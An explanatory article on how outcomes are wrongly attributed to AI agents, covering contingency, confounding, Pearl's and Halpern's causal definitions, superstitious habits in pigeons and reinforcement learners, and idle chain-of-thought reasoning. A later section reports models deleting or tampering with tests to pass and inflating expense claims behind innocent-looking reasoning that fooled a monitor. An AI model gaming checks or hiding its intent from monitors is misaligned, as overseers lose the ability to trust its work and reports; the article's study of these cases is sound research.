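# Mistaking Coincidence for an AI Agent's Causal Influence

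## What does it mean to say that an agent caused an outcome?

Causal attribution for AI agents means finding out whether something an AI system did brought about a later outcome. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in steps, such as calling tools or making moves in a game, and receives their results. Engineers attribute outcomes to agents when they debug a failed run, and investigators do so after an incident. They make a false attribution when they name an agent, or one of its steps, as the cause of an outcome it did not cause. They can also make the opposite mistake and overlook an effect the agent had.

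In a hypothetical case, a coding agent that maintains a company's servers edits a configuration file at 14:00, and the company's payment service fails at 14:04. A monitor (any person, program or model that watches an agent and reports what it did) reads two records of those four minutes. The first is the agent's trajectory, the ordered record of what it saw, what it did and how its run ended. The second is the server's audit log, a time-stamped record of events that the company keeps so that it can trace each event to whoever caused it. The monitor reports that the edit brought the service down. It may well be right, but so far its only evidence is temporal proximity, the closeness in time between the action and the outcome.

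### Contingency

The monitor has looked at one action and one failure. To find out whether failures go with the agent's activity at all, it also needs the occasions when the agent acted and nothing broke, when something broke without the agent, and when neither happened. Psychologists who study causal judgement boil these four counts down to one number, the contingency, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

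*Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) explains that a positive value suggests that the cause generates the outcome, while a negative value suggests that the cause prevents it. The value is zero when the cause has no effect.

Suppose the company cuts its log into 1,000 windows of five minutes and counts errors.

| | Windows | With an error | Error rate |
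|---|---|---|---|
| Agent active | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Agent idle | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Both rates are 5%, so ΔP is zero. Yet 40 of the 50 errors (80%) fall in windows when the agent was active, simply because it is active in 80% of all windows. An investigator who starts from the errors and looks back for something nearby will find the agent four times out of five, and such chance pairings are common in a busy log. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who did not. The patients who took the pill did recover, but their recoveries are no evidence that it worked. People find this hard to see unaided. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco, Yarritu and colleagues, 2015) compares the problem to judging size by eye, which works well enough until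 something important depends on the answer and a tape measure is needed.

The zero in the table is only an estimate. With 200 idle windows, and assuming the windows are independent, its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 percentage points in either direction, so the data are consistent with a modest effect, harmful or helpful.

### Confounding

A contingency above zero also does not prove that the agent caused the outcome. Suppose the company collects a second batch of time windows and records whether each fell in a busy or a quiet hour.

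| Period | Agent | Windows | With an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Active | 700 | 56 | 8% |
| Busy | Idle | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Quiet | Active | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Quiet | Idle | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Both | Active | 800 | 57 | 7.1% |
| Both | Idle | 300 | 10 | 3.3% |

The agent makes no difference to the error rate within either busy or quiet hours. Yet in the last two rows, which combine busy and quiet hours, errors are twice as common when the agent is working, with a ΔP of 3.8 percentage points. The gap appears because busy hours produce more errors whether or not the agent is working, and 700 of the agent's 800 active windows are busy, compared with 100 of the 300 idle windows. Load is a confounder because it affects both the agent's activity and the outcome, which makes them occur together.

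We need facts that are not in the table to decide whether to compare like with like within each period, which looks like the obvious remedy. Specifying those facts requires some technical concepts.

### Observing x and doing x

Much of that machinery comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 1994, uses the example of a barometer. Someone who observes a low reading learns something about an incoming storm, but someone who forces the needle to the same reading does not. Ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x), handles the observation but cannot express the forcing. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when a deliberate action from outside, called an intervention, holds X at the value x.

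A structural causal model gives the notation its meaning. The model has one equation for each variable of interest, and each equation describes a mechanism that fixes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, liken the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, because it runs in one direction only. For the company's server three equations will do:

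- load = f
- agent activity = g(load, background)
- error = h(load, agent activity, background)

To work out the effect of do(agent active), we replace the second equation with "agent activity = on" and leave the other two unchanged. Load still influences errors but no longer influences whether the agent is active, so busy hours can no longer make the agent look responsible for errors that load caused.

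The company cannot always run that experiment, but it can sometimes calculate the result from its ordinary records. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, sets out when. The variables used to sort the data must not be effects of the action, and together they must block every "back-door" path, meaning every chain of influence that links action to outcome by way of the action's own causes. If load meets both conditions, one takes the error rate in each period and weights it by that period's share of all windows:

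P(error | do(active)) = 0.08 × 800/1,100 + 0.01 × 300/1,100 ≈ 6.1%

The same sum for do(idle) also gives 6.1%, so the effect of the agent is zero.

Now suppose the counts are the same, but the agent's own requests are what make an hour busy. Load is then a step on the causal path from the agent to the error, so comparing within periods hides the effect at issue. The pooled difference of 3.8 points becomes the right estimate, provided nothing else confounds it. An investigator who "controlled for load" would clear an agent that had roughly doubled the error rate. Logging more data on the same three variables would not show which explanation is right. As Pearl puts it, "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", one that observation alone cannot test. Switching the agent on and off at random would test the assumption here.

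### The but-for test and its two failures

These rates cover many windows, but the company also wants to know whether the agent's edit caused one failure, at 14:04. That requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in this same case if the agent had left the file alone. Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as an object without which its effect "never had existed". Lawyers call this the but-for test, and according to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), it is perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must pay for an injury. To apply it in a structural model, we keep the background factors as they were that day, replace the agent's equation with "no edit", and solve the remaining equations again. The edit passes the test if the service now stays up.

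Often that is all one needs. The test breaks down when the outcome had more than one route open to it.

Suppose that the edit deletes the address of the database at the same moment that the service's security certificate expires, and that either event alone would stop the service. The service would still have failed if only one of them had happened, so by the but-for test neither event caused the outage, which is left without a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gives the example of lightning and an arsonist's match that are each enough to burn a forest down. If the fire had needed both, each would have passed the but-for test.

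Pre-emption is the other hard case. Suppose the agent writes a wrong address into the file at 14:00. A faulty script was due to write the same wrong address at 14:03, but it finds the file already changed and stops. At 14:04 the service reads the file and fails. The agent's edit fails the but-for test, because without it the script would have written the same address and the service would have failed at the same minute. Yet the address that made the service fail was the one the agent wrote. In the stock example from the literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Nearly everyone wants to say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later.

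Halpern repairs the test by allowing some facts to stay frozen while the suspected cause changes. Under his definition X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both really happened.
2. For some set of other variables (possibly none), holding them at the values they actually took and changing X makes the outcome disappear.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire; dropping it and sneezing does not count as the cause.

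In the rock example, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. No fact we could hold fixed in this way makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. Likewise, in the server example, if we hold fixed the fact that the script wrote nothing and remove the agent's edit, the file keeps its correct address. The edit was therefore a cause, unlike the script's place in the schedule.

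In a case of overdetermination, the edit and the expired certificate are each enough to stop the service. Undoing the edit while the certificate stays expired does not save the service. Only changing both events does, so the pair is the cause and the edit is "part of a cause". Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Pearl, let the other variables take values they did not actually have, and under those versions each event is a cause in its own right. Halpern concedes that one might prefer the older answer, but the newer definition distinguishes outcomes that needed both events from outcomes that either event alone would have produced.

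The same problem arises with credit as with blame. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never poisoned it, so the victim lives. The older definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, and most people would disagree. Under the modified definition, the antidote is at most part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use the poison. An agent is in the same position as the bodyguard if it blocks an attack nobody was going to launch and then reports that it kept the service running.

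These cases matter for automated diagnosis. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which several language-model agents work together, found that most methods for tracing failures still assume a single cause with a single effect. If two agents each made a mistake that was enough to cause the failure, such a method has to pick one of them. Dividing the blame between steps is a separate problem.

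The result of the repaired test also depends heavily on which variables the model includes. If a model of the rock-throwing has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's and Billy's roles are identical, so the model must also include whose rock hit. Similarly, if a log showed the agent's edit and the start of the script, but not which of them had written the address that the service read, it would support only the cruder model. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give opposite verdicts about the same event. They count this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model better represents what happened. That seems right for incident investigations, where the dispute is usually about missing facts rather than the meaning of "cause".

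The definition isn't final either. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, only that it is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later reconstructions, including a 2025 extension by Sander Beckers to models in which the same causes can lead to different results. Language-model agents require a model of that kind because they often pick their next action partly at random.

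### Risk, cause and responsibility

"The agent caused the outage" can answer three separate questions, and reports on incidents often slide from one to another.

**Does this kind of action raise the risk?** This question is about type causality, as in the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. It can be answered by comparing error rates under do(active) and do(idle). An agent's edits may raise the risk of outages in general but have played no part in a particular outage.

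**Did this action cause this outcome?** This is a question of actual causality, such as whether David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer. Even if a certain kind of edit is usually harmless, one such edit may have brought the service down at 14:04. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges causal questions on three levels (seeing, doing and imagining) and argues that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one. Even a perfect drug trial does not show how a particular treated patient would have fared without the drug. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the decisions of AI agents, applies the same levels. It allows association to be used for screening and generating hypotheses, but not to support claims about what would have happened otherwise.

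Rates can still bear on a single case if one adds assumptions. Pearl's 2009 survey defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. In court, epidemiologists have often used the excess risk ratio as a substitute, which is the difference between the rates among the exposed and the unexposed, divided by the rate among the exposed. For the pooled rows of the busy-and-quiet table, that gives (7.1 − 3.3)/7.1, or about 53%. Civil courts ask whether it is "more probable than not" that the harm would have been absent but for the defendant's act, and 53% would meet that standard against the agent. Pearl adds a term that corrects for confounding. If load drives the agent's activity, the correction is minus 53 points and the probability falls to zero.

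That zero also depends on the assumption that the agent never prevents an error that would otherwise have happened. Without this assumption, Pearl's bounds on the probability for these counts are 0 and 1. An agent that caused some failures and prevented equally many would produce the same table.

An agent's responsibility for an outcome depends on more than whether it caused the outcome. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) distinguishes cause, which is all or nothing, from degree of responsibility and degree of blame. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has responsibility 1 for the result, while a voter in an 11–0 election has responsibility 1/6, because five others must switch before that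 one vote is decisive. Degree of blame is the action's expected degree of responsibility, given what the person who acted believed, or should have believed, beforehand. Suppose one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame of 1/10.

Research on agents does not always distinguish these terms. Qi and colleagues define failure attribution as finding the "responsible agents" and the critical steps. Here "responsible" means roughly "the place where the error entered", which is a claim about cause. Suppose the operator had told the coding agent that the configuration file was no longer in use. If nothing else would have brought the service down, the agent's edit caused the outage and has responsibility 1. The agent's blame, on Chockler and Halpern's measure,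 depends on how likely it was, given what the operator said, that the file was still in use. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the moral question of whether the operator or anyone else did wrong, since answering it would require weighing intentions and the alternatives available at the time.

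## How does a learning agent come to repeat actions that do nothing?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. The training algorithm has to identify which of the agent's earlier actions led to each reward, a problem computer scientists call credit assignment. Most algorithms strengthen whatever the agent did before the reward, so an action with no effect can become more frequent simply because a reward happened to follow it. Behaviour that persists for this reason is called superstitious behaviour, a term that comes from an experiment on pigeons.

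### Skinner's pigeons

Psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described how eight hungry pigeons behaved when they were fed at regular intervals. He kept each bird at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a food hopper swung within reach and stayed there for five seconds. The bird's actions had no effect on when food came, so the contingency ΔP was zero for every action.

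Six of the eight nevertheless developed habits so distinct that two observers' counts of them agreed perfectly. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads from side to side, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

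Skinner thought the explanation was obvious. A bird happens to be doing something when food appears, and this makes it a little more likely to do the same thing again. If the next meal comes soon, the bird will probably be repeating the act, which strengthens the habit further. A long wait works against this, because the bird repeats the act many times without getting food. Fifteen seconds between feedings was very effective and one minute much less so, although an established habit could survive longer gaps.

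One bird, fed once a minute, developed a habit of hopping from its right foot to its left. When Skinner switched the feeder off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hopping returned when he switched the feeder back on. He then switched it off until the hopping died out again, but when he turned it back on, the bird began walking about the cage and never resumed hopping. This replacement is probably the best evidence in the paper that the bird acquired its particular habit by accident.

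But this evidence comes from a single bird. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) points out that nearly all of Skinner's descriptions were anecdotal and that his only quantitative record was of the hopping bird. Researchers who observed more systematically saw something different.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) fed four pigeons on a timer for dozens of sessions, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged eight seconds. An observer recorded 16 kinds of activity. Soon after a meal the birds circled, flapped or pecked the floor, and these "interim" activities varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval each bird switched to a "terminal response" and usually kept it up until the food came. All four ended with the same terminal response, pecking the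 wall that held the food opening.

Skinner's account does not easily explain how the birds came to peck. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and no other act coincided with food so often. Accidental reward should have strengthened this behavior, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. In one bird, the change happened between the seventh and eighth sessions, with no earlier pecking that a reward could have strengthened. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that a pigeon expecting food starts to peck because that is what it does with food, although they conceded that this did not explain every case.

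In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) fed four pigeons on Skinner's schedule in a larger chamber. The birds behaved almost identically from the first sessions. They stepped along the hopper wall, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts, but never pecked it. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, pigeons circled it much as they do when they search the ground for seeds. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers the species' own food-seeking behaviour, and that the layout of the cage determines which parts of it appear.

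To make accidental reinforcement more likely, they also trained some birds to peck or turn before switching them to food delivered by a timer. Ingvarsson and Fernandez recount that these birds also tended towards the common wall-directed behaviour. Other laboratories taught pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivered the food regardless, and pecking often fell to almost nothing. People also seem fairly resistant to forming superstitions. In a study by the psychologist Koichi Ono, only three of 20 students with levers to pull developed a consistent one.

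Some researchers still defend the underlying mechanism. In *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025) argue that a reward can take control of a behaviour just by being close to it in time, and that this effect falls exponentially as the delay grows. Rats fed on a timer normally drink just after a meal, but rats that had water only in the last 30 seconds before food learned to drink then. Their evidence also shows that contingency matters. Rats that could bring food sooner by licking a spout licked about four times as much as partners that were fed at the same moments regardless of what they did.

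So Skinner may have been right that coincidence can build a habit but wrong about how often he saw this happen. Pigeons are poor subjects for settling the question because they arrive with so much behaviour of their own, whereas an artificial learner can start with none.

### How chance alone fixes a habit

Take an agent with two actions, A and B, that chooses A with probability p. Whichever it chooses, it receives a reward with the same probability r. After a reward, the learning rule moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction α of the way towards 1:

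- If the agent chose A, p becomes p + α(1 − p).
- If it chose B, the probability of B rises by the same rule, so p becomes p − αp.

The probability p that the agent does A changes only when a reward arrives. Suppose p = 0.5 and the learning rate α = 0.1. A reward after A raises p to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, while a reward after B lowers it to 0.45. At 0.55, the agent is slightly more likely to be doing A when the next reward arrives, which is the loop Skinner described.

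It looks as though the loop must favour whichever action is ahead. On average it doesn't:

E[change in p] = r × [p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp] = 0

The agent receives rewards more often after the more common action, but each reward raises that action's probability by less because it is already closer to 1, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Although the average change in p is zero, each step has a variance of rα²p(1 − p), which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so p keeps wandering until it gets stuck near 0 or 1. The product p(1 − p) measures how mixed the agent's behaviour is, and its expected value is multiplied by 1 − α² with every reward. With α = 0.1, the expected value falls by 1% per reward, so it halves about every 69 rewards and is below 1% of its starting value after 500. By then almost every agent is doing one thing nearly all the time. Of the agents that started at 0.5,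 half will settle on A and half on B, although the actions were equally good throughout. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival spreads through a small population or vanishes from it by chance.

If every choice earns a reward, then once the probability of B has fallen to 0.001, the agent has about a 1% chance of ever trying B again. If it never does, it collects no more evidence on how often rewards follow B. An investigator could not then calculate ΔP from the agent's later history, because the table's row for B would be empty.

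The outcome also depends on the agent's starting tendencies. An agent that begins with p = 0.8 has an 80% chance of ending on A. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how the starting point of training influences what reinforcement learning produces, and its main ideas include "rich-get-richer dynamics".

Chance can even lead an agent to settle on the action that earns less reward. Suppose that A earns a reward 50% of the time and B 55% of the time. The average change now favours B, but with α = 0.1, an agent that starts out equally likely to choose either still settles on A a little over a quarter of the time, by a standard approximation from population genetics. With α = 0.01, fewer than one agent in 10,000 does so, because smaller steps give the difference in reward more trials to outweigh chance. If the two actions earn rewards equally often, smaller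 steps only delay the point at which the agent settles on one of them.

Game developers have run into this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play a skating game between two teams of three. The whole team received a reward when any member made progress and a penalty when the opponents did, so agents regularly received credit or blame for what other players had done. Iskander and colleagues named superstition as a risk of this shared reward and enlarged the batches, so that the algorithm averaged over more experience before each update. In the toy learner, averaging N independent outcomes before each update would divide the variance of the update by N.

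They also blocked actions the game did not allow at that moment, such as a dash the player had just used. Choosing a forbidden action changes nothing in the game, but it can still be credited when a teammate scores, so the agent may keep choosing it. Before they blocked such choices, training was unstable, and when penalties were in use the agents ended up not acting at all. It seems that agents can also abandon useful actions that are wrongly blamed for penalties.

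### Discounting as a bet on temporal proximity

The toy learner receives its reward immediately after acting. In most tasks many actions come before a reward, and the algorithm must divide the credit among them. The usual starting point is the return, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow an action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition:

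G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the credit by γ. An action 30 steps before a reward therefore keeps 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 of the credit at γ = 0.99, but only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04 at γ = 0.9.

Discounting assumes that causes come shortly before their effects. This is often reasonable, because the longer the gap, the more other events could explain the reward. But γ contains no information about how the task works. Discounting follows the same rule as the monitor that attributed a server failure to an edit made four minutes earlier. At γ = 0.9, an idle action one step before the reward is credited with 0.9 of the reward, about 21 times as much as the action that produced it, if that action came 30 steps before the reward.

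With enough experience the idle action loses this advantage, because the agent also tries other actions at that point and still gets the reward. But the true cause's effect reaches the algorithm at 4% of its real size, so ordinary noise can hide it for a very long time. Something similar may happen in animals, if López-Tolsa and Pellón are right that the effect of a reward falls exponentially with delay.

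### The agents that ran to the corner

The best-known case of apparent superstition in an artificial agent involves a delay of just this length. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) tested a then-popular algorithm, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), on small video games designed to mislead it. In A2C, one part, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, predicts the return. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic predicted. For each game, the researchers trained five agents from different random starts, on five million frames of play.

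In the game Invest, the agent collects a few coins and can then give points to one of three bankers by walking onto that banker. The banker disappears with the points and returns later with a larger sum. The last two columns below show what each deal is worth at the moment of investing, assuming that each tick of the game's clock counts as one step and points count directly as reward.

| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in ticks | Net value at γ = 0.99 | Net value at γ = 0.9 |
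|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | +0.7 | −2.8 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | +1.2 | −7.0 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | −1.0 | −5.0 |

At γ = 0.9, every deal is a loss after discounting. At γ = 0.99, only Blue is, and Red is worth the most. The untrained agents moved at random, met all three bankers by chance and scored fairly well. As training went on, they learned to avoid the immediate loss of points and gave up Blue, then Red, then Green, in order of delay. Later they rediscovered only Green. Discounting at 0.99 would explain why they gave up Blue but not Red. They probably gave up Red because it is hard to connect a payment with something that happened 60 ticks earlier.

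All five agents learned the same odd routine. They collected the coins, invested with Green, then ran to the far right of the board and waited in the top or bottom corner. When Green reappeared, they ran back, invested again and returned to their corner. They would have earned more by waiting beside the banker, because they could have reinvested at once. The A2C agents averaged 69.6 points. Of six planning programs, which search ahead with a simulator of the game instead of learning from reward, the best averaged 190.12 and the other five scored between 1 and 17.5.

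Bontrager and colleagues compare this to Skinner's pigeons. They assume that an agent once wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when the payment came, and from then on repeated both the investing and the trip to the corner. It had to keep investing to get paid, but there was little pressure to drop the trip. The choice of corner fits this explanation, since it differed between agents, and when the researchers repeated the training, the agent settled on another spot.

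Bontrager and colleagues also noticed that the walk across the board took about as long as the payment took to arrive. This suggests a rival explanation, in which the walk served as a clock. An agent trained in the usual way for such games sees only the last few frames. If it stands beside the spot where the banker vanished, the screen looks the same 2 ticks after the investment as 28 ticks after, so the critic cannot predict whether payment is near. If the agent walks, its position shows how much time has passed. The critic can learn that the corner comes just before a payment, then that the tile before the corner does, and so on back to the banker. Bontrager and colleagues write that the board let the agent "embody the delay through movement", and they suspect that a larger board might have allowed it to learn the slower bankers too.

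Animals sometimes behave similarly while they wait. Staddon and Simmelhag mention that pigeons that must space out their pecks to earn food often pace or turn in circles between pecks.

Both explanations can be partly true, since the agent may have first walked to that corner by chance and kept doing so because it needed a clock. If the walk is a clock, an agent that can see a countdown on the screen should need it less and learn to wait by the banker, whereas an agent whose walk is merely left over from a lucky accident should have no such reason to change. Under either explanation, the walk doesn't affect the payment, so someone who tested only for that effect would call it useless, even if the agent could learn to invest only by using the walk as a clock.

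### Credit for every token

Credit is assigned differently when language models learn from reward. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as an action. Yang and colleagues report that the reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, that the discount factor γ is commonly 1, and that nearly all methods assign credit by the full return. Under these conditions, every token gets the same value, the final reward R, so the algorithm no longer gives more credit to actions closer to the reward.

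For example, in a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result, called the advantage, to every token of that answer. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. In a correct answer, the phrase "Hmm, let me think about this" gets the same advantage as the line of algebra that solved the problem.

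On average, this does not favour tokens that make no difference. Given the same preceding text, the model picks its next token partly at random, so each pick works like a small randomised trial. If "Hmm" has no effect on the final answer, the model will do equally well after picking something else, and the credit for the alternatives will cancel the credit for "Hmm". The kind of confounding that made the server agent appear to be at fault in busy hours therefore averages out too. Noise remains, however, and it can affect any of the thousands of tokens in a long answer.

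An idle phrase is then like action A in the toy learner. The expected change in its probability is zero, but the probability can still drift. The phrase can also spread from places where it helps to similar places where it doesn't, because the same network produces the output in both. It may also have been useful earlier in training, and rewarding only the outcome doesn't systematically remove it once it stops mattering.

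### Reasoning left over from training

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses that last possibility. Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The essay's author had expected training to remove every useless token from this text, but came to think that much of it is a historical leftover, like a vestigial organ.

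In the main example, a model plays a loan officer who must approve or reject applications. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, a chain of thought that happens to mention the right attribute steers the model towards the rewarded answer, so training reinforces that reasoning. Meanwhile, the model may learn to apply the rule in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network to produce the next token. After that, the written reasoning neither raises nor lowers the reward.

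Andy Arditi, a researcher who had worked on the loan experiment, tested this by making the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning first. The model followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases when it reasoned. Without reasoning, it followed the rule in 73.6% of cases under the original instructions, which included a request for reasoning, and in 81.3% under instructions to give only a recommendation. The essay concludes that the network can follow the rule without reasoning first "most of the time", and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

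If half of the applications deserved approval, guessing would score 50%, and the model kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing. It may have lost the rest because of the strange format, as the author believes, or because the reasoning had contributed to its score. The eight-point gap between the two sets of instructions shows that format matters, but not how much of the remaining loss it explains.

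The researchers also varied the hidden rule. When the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, a model that mentioned income would usually reach the right answer. When the rule was to approve those with a negative net income, mentioning it would usually lead the model to the wrong answer. Across the attributes tested, training tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if using it had gone with correct answers at the start, and less often if using it had gone with wrong ones. The essay interprets this as evidence that training reinforces reasoning for its correlation with reward, not its usefulness. But early in training, mentioning an attribute probably influenced the answer as well, so the result can't show which of these was responsible. It does show that what a model writes at the end of training depends on what was rewarded at the beginning.

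The author also applies the idea, more speculatively, to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. When rewarded only for the outcome, the model briefly stated its plan and deleted the tests. When a monitor penalised any mention of cheating, the model wrote a long, apparently sincere attempt at the problem and then tampered with the tests anyway. The author suggests the attempt was left over from early runs in which the model really did try, gave up and cheated, rather than being a show put on for the monitor. On this account, the penalty removed only the runs in which the model admitted cheating.

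One reader of the essay expected such leftovers to mostly disappear if training also penalised length, rewarded only the outcome and used inputs like those in the test. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but warned that it might push models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. Another reader asked about problems too long for one forward pass, such as a 20-line proof. The author replied that the model might handle five lines in each pass and still write out all 20. This is possible, but it would make only part of the text redundant.

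A third commenter described an experiment in which a model filing expense claims was rewarded for larger payments but penalised for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate the figures while writing innocent reasoning. The claims stayed inflated even when the commenter scrambled or deleted that reasoning, their supposed cause, which makes this result clearer than the loan test's. But the commenter failed to build a case in which the behaviour needed planning and still got past the monitor.

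### How much of the reasoning affects the answer?

Answering this for many tasks requires a measure. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, proposed one in April 2026 and called it Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut a chain of thought off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and record p_k, the probability that it gives the answer it eventually gave. They compare this with p_T, the same probability after all T tokens, and average over every cutting point:

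CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. A CIR of zero means that cutting the reasoning short never changed the probability of the answer. A model that stayed at 50% until the end and then became certain would score about 0.22 or 0.31, depending on the base of the logarithm.

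Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards that depended on the answer. CIR fell during training on 19 of them and finished below 0.1 on 18. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, for instance, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan, but on geometry problems the model wrote out calculations that its answer depended on. CIR rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

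As a check, they trained the model again on the same tasks without reasoning. A second score measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Where both scores ended low, the model that reasoned was on average about five points less accurate than the one that answered directly. Where at least one score was high, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

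The unfamiliar format is less of a problem here than in the loan experiment. Interrupting a model's chain of thought may well disturb its answers, but that would raise CIR, so it cannot explain the low scores. The averaging is a more serious weakness. If the first tenth of a chain of thought settles the answer and the rest is padding, CIR cannot exceed a tenth of its maximum, even though the opening was essential. A low score therefore shows that most of the tokens did little, but the comparison with direct answering is needed to show that the model could have done without the remaining tokens too.

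The results also come from small models, the largest with seven billion parameters, and from puzzles that such models can often solve without writing anything down. Models should do less idle reasoning on longer problems. The effect is not inevitable, since Yu and colleagues raised CIR by first training the model on a few dozen worked examples, or by adding CIR to the reward. Researchers still don't know which training pressures make a habit spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring those pressures, so that researchers can quantitatively test explanations like the one in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*.

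## How can training credit only the decisions that mattered?

An action that does nothing still collects credit when the learning rule looks only at what came after it. The remedy is to compare the action with the other things the agent might have done at that moment. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the agent's situation and a is the action it takes. Q is the average final reward if the agent takes a and then acts as usual. V is the average final reward if the agent also chooses its action at s as usual, so V is the average of Q over all the available actions, weighted by how often the agent picks each one at s.

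Suppose an agent searching for the answer to a question succeeds 45% of the time from its present position (V = 0.45), but 55% of the time after one particular query (Q = 0.55). That query has an advantage of 0.10. If the question is so easy that the agent succeeds 90% of the time whatever it searches for, Q and V are both 0.9, so every query has an advantage of zero even though a reward nearly always follows. Every turn and hop of Skinner's pigeons also had an advantage of zero.

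The advantage is closely related to the contingency ΔP. If an agent either acts, with probability p, or does nothing, the advantage of acting is (1 − p) × ΔP. An action that fully determines the outcome (ΔP = 1) therefore has an advantage of only 0.01 once the agent takes it 99% of the time. A small advantage suits training at that point, because there is almost nothing left to change, but it makes the advantage a poor measure of how much the outcome depended on the action.

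A decision's effect is hard to measure because a run shows only the outcome of the action the agent took, not the outcomes the other actions would have had.

### Learned baselines

V is the baseline in this formula, and some methods use a very crude one. GRPO uses a group average, which removes the credit that comes from a question being easy but doesn't distinguish between decisions within an answer.

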